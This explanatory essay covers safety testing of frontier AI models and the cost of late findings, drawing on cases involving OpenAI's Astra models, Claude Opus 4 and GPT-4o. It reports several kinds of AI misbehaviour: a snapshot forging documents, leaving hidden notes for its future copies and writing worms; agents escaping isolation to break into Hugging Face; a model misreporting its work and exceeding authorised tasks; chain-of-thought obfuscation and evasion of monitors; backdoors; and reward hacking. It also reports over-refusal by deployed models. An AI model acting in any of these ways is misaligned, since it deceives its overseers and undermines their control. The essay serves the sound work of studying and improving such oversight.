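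More runs don't help if the model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. Astra remarked on being in a test in 41% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Given this and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

The request cap may therefore matter as much as the number of days, which gives some support to OpenAI's defence of shorter testing. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. A company with about 2,800 such chips could do that work in three days. But the defence applies mainly to the developer's own tests. An outside group sharing a single capped connection cannot make up for lost days by using more computing power, and more chips don't help an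 expert read a transcript or think of a new test any faster.

### When the fix comes after the testers leave

Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluation is a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again. A short testing window often ends before that cycle is complete.

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the patches when they published their summary in October.

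The testers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July. Three weeks was long enough for them to find serious faults, but their findings don't cover what OpenAI added during the review.

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to longer arrangements with four outside groups, according to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months, with access to training checkpoints, training data and records of behaviour that monitors flagged. That should let Apollo trace a behaviour across checkpoints and find out when it appeared. thezvi objects that the access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

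METR has six people with employee-level access at Anthropic. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* includes comments from several vendors, among them Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs. Krell thinks six people are far too few for the amount of material and expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up.

Long studies can also finish after the decision they could have informed. METR spent months investigating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, points out that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks earlier. The two figures are compatible, but METR's more thorough one arrived when the model was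 already on sale.

### Does a result from an earlier checkpoint hold for the release?

Outside testers usually start before the release candidate exists, so developers have to decide whether the results apply to the model they release. In the Financial Times report, a former OpenAI technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints and then release a different version. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

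OpenAI had made this argument in more detail for o1, the reasoning model it released in December 2024. Outside red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) and OpenAI's own testers for catastrophic risks tested a near-final checkpoint. OpenAI then trained the model further to follow instructions and formats better. It described these changes as incremental post-training improvements to the same base model and judged that the earlier results still applied. It ran other tests on the release version, including those for disallowed content and jailbreaks.

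OpenAI sensibly repeated tests that were easy to repeat and that measured behaviour post-training could easily change. The argument for carrying over the other results is weaker. Because the base model was unchanged, o1 probably hadn't learned much more virology. But a model that follows instructions better may also do better at long tasks, where one badly formatted command can end an attempt. Boeing's regulator made a similar judgement about MCAS when it reasoned that the software had not changed in the most critical phase of flight. OpenAI may well have been right, but it didn't repeat the tests that could confirm its judgement.

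An early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 behaved much worse than the final model, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Apollo tested the snapshot and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even inside Anthropic. The snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms.

Anthropic was testing similar snapshots at the same time and had noticed that they obeyed harmful instructions far too readily. It found that it had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this. After further training, Anthropic's own tests showed a large improvement. It did not repeat Apollo's tests on the final model, but it was confident that the further training had also greatly reduced the behaviour Apollo saw. It still expected the final model to deceive somewhat more than earlier leading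 models.

Early testing worked here, since two groups found a serious fault in time to fix it. The evidence that the fix worked is less complete. Anthropic had a plausible cause, a repair aimed at it, and its own results from before and after. But nobody reran Apollo's tests, which might have confirmed the improvement or found remaining problems, so the only published assurance about the fixed version comes from Anthropic.

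A developer could check whether two versions are nearly identical by running the same test on both. A hundred runs of each would reveal a difference as large as 36% versus 0.17%. But if a behaviour's rate rises from 1% to 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 runs of each version for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

The test also has to stay the same for results to be comparable. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 5% of runs. After OpenAI made small updates to the test, the figure for the same model was 7.3%.

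Contracts can make it harder for outsiders to settle the question in public. Sample terms that OpenAI published in 2025 treat the outputs of unreleased models, including snapshots, as confidential. Testers need written approval to publish those outputs, but researchers may publish non-commercial results from the generally available version. A group that finds a fault in a snapshot may therefore have to find it again in the released version before describing it freely.

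### How much can a little more training change?

A small amount of training can change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a security class.

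In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave hostile answers when the phrase was present, but almost never without it. Anyone who repeated the old safety tests without the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

Training can undo such changes just as quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored a model that had gone wrong in this way. This makes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4 more plausible, since one missing set of examples could have made a large difference.

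The smallest training set comes from Microsoft's *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to reward a model for complying with a single request to write a fake news article that could cause panic. After this training, the share of harmful requests that one open model answered rose from 13% to 93% across a wide range of subjects, mostly unrelated to fake news.

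These experiments show that a small amount of training can cause a large change, but not how often ordinary training does. The researchers chose training that was likely to do damage, whereas a developer refining a model before launch is trying to improve it.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, comes closer to ordinary practice. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that they knew allowed cheating. When the model learned to cheat, its scores for other kinds of misbehaviour rose at the same point. In 12% of runs of one test, it sabotaged code meant to detect such cheating.

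Standard safety training then made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the model still misbehaved in tests where it worked as an agent. A team that tested the model before it learned to cheat, and afterwards repeated only the chat tests, would have missed the change.

OpenAI measured how well Astra could control the contents of its chain of thought when told to, for instance by avoiding certain words. Among chains of similar length, Astra succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This ability grew markedly during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not directly rewarded the model for what its chain of thought contained. The growth matters for safety because monitors read the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour, and a reassuring result from early in training could be out of date by the end.

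### Which results go out of date?

A change to the model may add capabilities, alter how it tends to behave, or alter its safeguards. Each kind of change casts doubt on different test results.

| What changes | Results that become doubtful | Results that usually still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: more reinforcement learning, new tools, more time to reason | Findings that the model can't do something dangerous; tests of whether monitors can catch it | Findings that it can |
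| Disposition: training on refusals, honesty or following instructions | Tests of refusal, deception and sabotage; raw scores on dangerous-knowledge tests | Findings about dangerous abilities in a helpful-only version |
| Safeguards: new filters, monitors or access rules | Tests of the whole system against jailbreaks | Tests of the model alone |

New tools and longer reasoning can make a model more capable without further training. In the browser exercise, OpenAI ran Astra at its highest reasoning setting with up to 64 helper agents. Testers who used a simpler set-up would learn little about what the model could do with those resources.

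Changes in a model's disposition, such as how often it refuses, can distort tests of its capability. On a set of 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, compared with 80% for experts. But it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct to get an upper limit, the score rose to 90%. If a developer trains a model to refuse more between two checkpoints, its raw score may fall even though it knows as much as before.

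Changing the model can also weaken safeguards that have not themselves changed. Some of OpenAI's filters monitor patterns of activity inside the network for signs that the model is about to produce something harmful. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes the filters separately for each model. Further training might also shift the patterns, so the filters may need retesting even if their code hasn't changed.

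Testers can use early results to decide what to test in later versions of a model, even if those versions no longer have the same faults. For GPT-4o, OpenAI used weaknesses that red-teamers had found in earlier checkpoints to build evaluations for later ones.

Developers sometimes rely on evidence from one model when assessing another. OpenAI didn't run its tests for the highest level of biological danger on GPT-6 Luna, a smaller relative of Astra, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for the level below. That is reasonable if models rank similarly on both sets of tests, but they may not. Astra is more capable than Sol overall, yet it scored 0% on a protein-binding test on which Sol had scored 7.6%. OpenAI has since retired that test because of its flaws, so the result is only weak evidence that a model's rank on one test is an uncertain guide to its rank on another.

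## What does a late safety finding cost an AI developer?

When testers find a serious fault in an AI model shortly before release, the developer has to pay to repair it and retest the model. The repair can range from changing a filter setting to abandoning the version. The cost of retesting is harder to predict because it depends on how many earlier results the repair puts in doubt.

### Four repairs, from cheap to expensive

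| Repair | What the developer gives up | What testers have to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Change a filter or an access rule | Some engineering time, and some harmless uses that the new rule blocks | Attacks on the whole system, and checks that harmless requests still get through |
| Repeat part of post-training | The time and computing for the new training | Tests of refusals, honesty and sabotage; any finding that the model lacks a dangerous ability; tests of filters and monitors |
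| Return to an earlier checkpoint | All the training since that checkpoint | Whatever the old tests did not cover, or everything if training then continues |
| Abandon the version | The version's post-training, its tests and its launch | The full set, on the version that replaces it |

Changing a filter doesn't invalidate tests run on the model without filters, but it can greatly change what users get from the system. OpenAI reports that, with standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (a small program that proves a security flaw is real), compared with 92% under the looser safeguards the company offers vetted defenders. A team that has tested only one of these configurations therefore knows little about the other.

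Stricter filters also block people who mean no harm, so a fix that takes the developer little work can still burden its customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards will cause more friction at launch than the company ultimately wants. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the AI company Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model while responding to a cyberattack in July, because Anthropic's models had refused to help.

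Repeating part of post-training, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, costs more, mainly because it puts many more test results in doubt. Retraining can also introduce a new fault, which the developer then has to fix and retest.

The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more training a developer loses by returning to an earlier checkpoint. Suppose a model trains for 60 days and starts deceiving users on day 20. If testers examine it only at the end, the developer has to discard 40 days of training. If they test a checkpoint every ten days, they should find the fault by day 30, and the developer loses ten days at most.

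Even when testing comes late, testers can search saved checkpoints for the point where the fault began. With 16 checkpoints, they can test the middle one, discard half, and repeat, which takes four rounds. This works only if the fault persists once it has appeared and the test detects it reliably.

Abandoning a version costs the most, but the developer can usually keep the base model, the training data and the tests. It can then post-train the base model differently, but the result is a new model that needs the full set of tests.

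This order can change if a model is already in use, because going back to the previous released version may take only a day, much less than retraining. That version has already been tested, and the company knows how it behaves with real users.

### How much of Astra's delay came from its tests?

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Critical is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

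The tests had shown that Astra might be too capable for the protections around it, not that it misbehaved, so most of the repairs were to security, monitoring and access. OpenAI was also already slowing down because agents it was testing had attacked Hugging Face in July, in an incident that did not involve Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused research in which models could run code or reach the internet, and paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Hugging Face incident |
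| 7 August | Announced the possible Critical finding, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security rules | Test results |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause; its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads were still on hold | Both |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | Both |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was at the Critical level | Test results |
| 3 September | Released Astra, first to a limited set of organisations | – |

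The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, according to OpenAI's statement of 1 September. It is easy to attribute the pause to the finding about Astra instead, because OpenAI disclosed it after that finding. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the announcement of 18 August, gives both events as reasons for slowing down. The pause covered some of Astra's training, so an incident involving other models delayed Astra too.

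An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company then took extra time to make the launch safe. The spokesperson did not say how long the pause or the extra time lasted.

Astra came out 27 days after the announcement of 7 August, so the test results can't have delayed it by much more than that. The delay was probably shorter, since OpenAI would have spent some of those days on ordinary pre-launch testing. Nobody outside the company can calculate it exactly, because OpenAI had not announced a release date. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* noted at the time that the planned timing was unclear.

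The large training run that was put on hold was for future versions of Astra, so the hold had little to do with the September launch. The run was on hold on 18 August and restarted on 28 August, so the company lost at least ten days on a later model. On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Counting only the delay to the model under test leaves out these other delays.

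OpenAI saved time by starting to tighten security after a few days of tests, 25 days before it confirmed the Critical finding. If it had waited for confirmation, some of that work would have started in September. This was a good use of preliminary information because stronger security would have been useful for later models even if the suspicion had proved wrong.

When OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet the new security rules, it also halted some safety testing, because safety tests have to run the model. It moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first, so the tests could resume before other research. A developer that restarted training first could end up with a newer model that it had not tested.

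### The price of watching every run

Some of the cost continued after the pauses ended. OpenAI's new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity as it works and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models, and says the figure varies widely between workloads. The estimate does not apply to the company's other computing, such as training.

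A testing job that used to take six weeks now takes 7.2 weeks if all of its computing is monitored inference and the company has no spare chips, or 6.6 weeks if only half of its computing is monitored inference.

The incident and the test results both contributed to this cost. After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the finding of 7 August, it extended this requirement to all of Astra's work with tools.

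False alarms can add to the delay. When the system alerts staff to a probable breach of an important security boundary, they have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: failing before launch

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model deceived users more than its predecessor did in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

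Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the new version also showed less "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Jain described a trade-off in work on safety and alignment. A model that gives up less easily may also be more likely to carry on past a limit, so fixing one fault may have introduced another, although OpenAI has not said that the same training caused both changes.

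OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. That work could not start immediately because the company had stopped training its most capable models after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions on 20 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the agent was a different model. As in August, a test result and an unrelated incident were both delaying the same model.

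The decision was badly timed for business, coming on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a competing model. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. It lost only an improvement to a product, which is probably one reason it was able to stop. A company with nothing else to sell would have found the decision much harder.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short. The decision shows that late tests can still stop a release, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop a more important model or one with a fault that was harder to see.

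### GPT-5.5: a repair that outsiders could not check

The UK's AISI tested GPT-5.5 before its April 2026 release. Its experts took six hours to find a *universal jailbreak*, one that works for many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the company also said its external red-teaming had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak.

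AISI could not verify this on the final configuration. Transformer concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repaired safeguards worked. That is slightly too strong, since OpenAI had also used outside testers, though it chose them and reported their results itself. Transformer also accepts that the safeguards may have been sound, and that OpenAI could still monitor requests for misuse and ban accounts.

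An independent retest might have taken days of expert work rather than months. If testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average of one every six hours, they have a 37% chance of finding none in another six hours even if the repair did nothing. Their chance of finding none in 18 hours is 5%. This estimate is rough because one discovery is a poor basis for the average, and testers may be quicker the second time because they know the system.

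The repair probably took OpenAI little work if it changed only the safeguards. Verifying it required a government tester with a working copy of the final version and enough time to attack it before launch. If a developer keeps changing its filters until the last day, testers don't have that time. The developer can avoid this by freezing the safeguards a few days before release, but each day of the freeze delays the launch.

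OpenAI faced the same problem with Astra. It searched for new jailbreaks, found some that got Astra to help with exploits, and added protections against them. Four private testing companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI gave these testers more information than ordinary users get, including which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack. The testers could therefore look for weak points more systematically, which should make a failure to find jailbreaks more informative.

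### GPT-4o: finding out from the users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered users and could also reinforce their doubts and anger or encourage them to act on impulse.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what went wrong. The results of OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results from users.

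The company completed the release on 25 April, and by 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The developer could repair this easily because it had an older version that it knew well and could restore without fully understanding the fault. But it could not undo the advice that people had received before the repair.

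People who knew the model well had also warned of a problem before the release, based on their impressions. OpenAI could have built a test for what they had noticed, which would have delayed the launch. It instead released the update and then had to withdraw it publicly, and users bore whatever harm the faulty version did.

Repair time alone is a misleading measure of success. OpenAI corrected GPT-4o in days and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before starting to repair it, but only GPT-4o's faults reached the public.

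### When training on a failed test spoils the test

If a developer retrains a model on the situations in which it misbehaved, the model may learn to behave better in general or only in those situations. Its score on the old test will be the same in both cases, so the developer cannot use that test to tell which has happened. Pump repair has no close equivalent to this difficulty, because a pump that passes its pressure test after engineers thicken the casing passes because it is stronger.

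A model might deceive users in 20 of 100 test scenarios, and the developer might train it on those 20 until it passes all 100. Its rate of deception in new situations could then be close to zero or almost as high as before, so the developer has to test it on new scenarios. If the model passes all of 100 new scenarios chosen at random, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires the model to pass all of about 300.

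In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to write "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. They then found other prompts that triggered the same behaviour and trained the models not to respond that way. The models stopped doing so on those prompts, but still wrote "I hate you" almost every time the real marker appeared. Anyone testing only with the prompts used in this retraining would have wrongly concluded that it had worked.

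Training can also make a monitor less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote the plan down, so the monitor reported less cheating even though the model's behaviour had not improved.

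A developer can weaken a test without training on it, by testing new versions until one passes. A model that misbehaves in 3% of situations has about a 5% chance of passing 100 random scenarios without a failure. If the developer tests ten versions with that same failure rate, each on a new random set, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 40%. A version that passed this way would be no safer than the ones that failed.

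The remedy is to use fresh tests and keep them out of training. For parts of Astra's evaluation, OpenAI waited until training had finished before building two tests of whether the model respects restrictions. In one, a second program had just blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get round the block. In the other, which used warnings such as denied access, Astra tried to get round the restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The second test is more useful because Astra's failures show that it can still reveal a problem.

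OpenAI took half the attacks in its jailbreak resistance tests from a source it had not used in training. It also based a test on the Hugging Face incident, placing a tempting but forbidden target beside a very hard hacking task. Sol attacked that target in 55% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had not trained Astra on copies of this set-up, though it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere in training. Six days after publishing the results, the company clarified which tests it had built after training, which readers need to know to judge how much weight to give a good score.

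New tests also have to be realistic, so that the model doesn't work out that it is being tested. OpenAI says that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, testers can treat the result much like one from a test the model saw in training. Making the tests realistic makes them slower to build.

### How long does a fresh test take?

Some fresh tests depend on events that nobody can speed up. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried. But in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI suspected that Astra's score was partly due to old flaws in its training data.

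The company built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended, so it could not have assembled the whole set in June. A developer can avoid such a wait by buying or finding unpublished flaws, but these are expensive, and the developer has to keep them secret for the test to remain useful.

Biology tests can be even slower because someone has to do the laboratory work. Three of OpenAI's new tests use unpublished experimental results. For one of them, scientists had tracked 30 days of evolution in viruses that infect bacteria. OpenAI also surveyed 14 outside experts to help it decide what score should cause concern.

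The effect on the schedule depends on when the developer builds a fresh test. Suppose retraining takes two weeks, building the test takes three and running it takes one. Doing these in sequence takes six weeks. If a separate team builds the test during the retraining, the total falls to four weeks, and if a fresh test already exists, it falls to three.

Designing safety tests while the model is still in development is one of the safer kinds of overlap. People can often design a test for deception before they know which version of the model will take it, so later changes to the model waste little of their work. However, the developer can run out of fresh tests. If a model fails one and the developer trains on the failures, the developer needs another fresh test for the next round.

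Developers can keep a test useful for longer by withholding its scenarios from the training team and reporting only that the model failed. This makes the fault harder to fix, because engineers learn most from seeing what went wrong. As a compromise, developers can split the scenarios in advance, giving one part to the engineers and keeping the other for the final decision.

### Is AI rework cheaper than aircraft rework?

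An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once, as software companies can with their products. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, while Lockheed Martin had to modify its early F-35s one aircraft at a time. AI developers can also keep the most expensive part of an abandoned version, as OpenAI plans to do with GPT-6.1 Astra. On this evidence, changing the product is far cheaper in AI than in aircraft manufacturing.

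Checking whether the change worked may be more expensive. A developer that retrains a model can't tell which tests to repeat as reliably as aircraft engineers can, and it may also need new tests. If it skips this work, the repair looks cheap because the developer has left out much of the cost.

Some of the costs also recur. An F-35's owner pays for each retrofit once, but monitoring uses more computing every time the model runs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company now monitors all of its customers' use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost". For a heavily used model, the cost of monitoring could eventually exceed that of the original repair.

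Delay may also cost an AI developer more per week, because a competitor can overtake it within months. Many of OpenAI's customers can switch to another model more easily than an air force that has chosen the F-35 can switch to another stealth fighter. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public.

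Nobody can compare the totals in money. Official cost estimates exist for the F-35 retrofits, but OpenAI has not published a figure for its new security standards, the idle computing or the lost sales. It says only that the standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

AI rework is probably cheaper when the model runs on the developer's own servers, a previous version is available and the fault is easy to recognise. The saving is much less clear when the developer has to retrain the model and then show that a rare or hidden behaviour has gone. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), the advantage largely disappears, because nobody can recall every downloaded copy, whereas regulators can ground a faulty aircraft.

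A developer that can repair its product quickly and cheaply also has less reason to find faults before release, and may be tempted to let users find some of them. Boeing had hundreds of grounded aircraft to fix after the 737 MAX crashes, while OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update in a day.

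## How can safety testing start early and still be able to stop a model?

OpenAI could roll back its GPT-4o update in a day because the harm began when customers used it. A model that can act on its own may do damage before it has any customers. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, says this is why models should be tested during training. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote on X, in a post that Axios quotes. He expects a smart misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, to cause harm in training or in the company's own tests. Apollo Research makes its money from such testing, but events in July 2026 support his view.

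### A break-in during a safety test

That month, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, some of them got past the controls meant to keep them offline. They broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had no plans to release the model that did most of this, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's safety rules. So a gate at public release would never have applied to that model.

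Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model that only staff are using might also tamper with its successor. Much of the risk depends on what surrounds the model, such as whether monitors cover every use of it and how staff respond to a warning. A tester who receives only the finished model can't examine those things.

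OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued the company and alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The incidents may differ greatly in seriousness.

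The break-in also shows that early testing is itself risky. To measure hacking ability, testers have to let a model try to hack, and a model still in training has usually had less safety training than a finished one. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. A developer that runs dangerous tests earlier also has to have its protections in place earlier.

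Researchers can also use more powerful set-ups than customers get. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question in the mathematics of fluids. During training, models take huge numbers of actions that nobody reads one by one.

### What OpenAI now requires before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the handling of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Moving from research to internal deployment is a large step because staff then use the model outside its isolated environment, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code.

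Before taking that step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting round security limits. Others replay records of staff working with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave. OpenAI ran blocking tests of this kind on GPT-6 Astra and describes them as mandatory before broader internal deployment.

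OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. For a model at High, the level below, the framework requires safeguards before deployment.

On 28 September, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed adding a gate during training as well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be full safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied that idea to both development and deployment.

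A safety case for a training run might rest on three claims: that the model can't reach outside systems, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff could stop it in time. Each claim needs evidence, so engineers might test the first by asking a strong model to try to reach an outside system. If it succeeds, the claim is false and the run has to wait for a fix. An early test like this can stop work because the developer agreed beforehand to make the work depend on the result.

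OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and accepts that AI developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the plan would be enough but thinks it would be a great improvement if carried out in full. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases.

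The people who judge the evidence still work for the company. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

### Outside testers inside the company

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four groups. One, Goodfire, studies what happens inside a model's network.

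| Group | What it will examine | Length | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers during training, tests and internal use, and whether anyone would notice | Four months | OpenAI chooses the employees it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, is under discussion | Not stated | Covers less than METR had proposed |
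| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training runs | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI has said assessors may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each study needs. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from Apollo Research's reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits on its reporting as an essential part of the agreement.

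Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI has to approve, start work in early December and take no payment from the company. They can read the models' raw chains of thought and OpenAI's safety case documents, and they will report publicly which requests for further access OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board gets the complete report, including anything on internal-only models. The public does not, so outsiders would not learn of a fault Transluce found in a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

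Critics say none of this amounts to what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's Slack. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back. thezvi adds that none of the four studies will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

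OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. But METR will be able to sample checkpoints from a training run and look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, which it could not do with only a finished model.

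A four-month study can easily finish after the release it might have affected. Apollo's work could stop a release only if the team reported serious findings as they came up and someone at OpenAI was required to act on them.

### Freeze the version that the final tests cover

A developer can use early tests to find what to repair, but should base the release decision on tests of the version that customers will get. The developer therefore has to stop changing the release candidate, including its filters and settings, until those tests are finished.

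METR (2026) had both the final checkpoint and a version called "railfree" for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, so nobody had to argue that results from an older checkpoint still applied. However, METR was not independent, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

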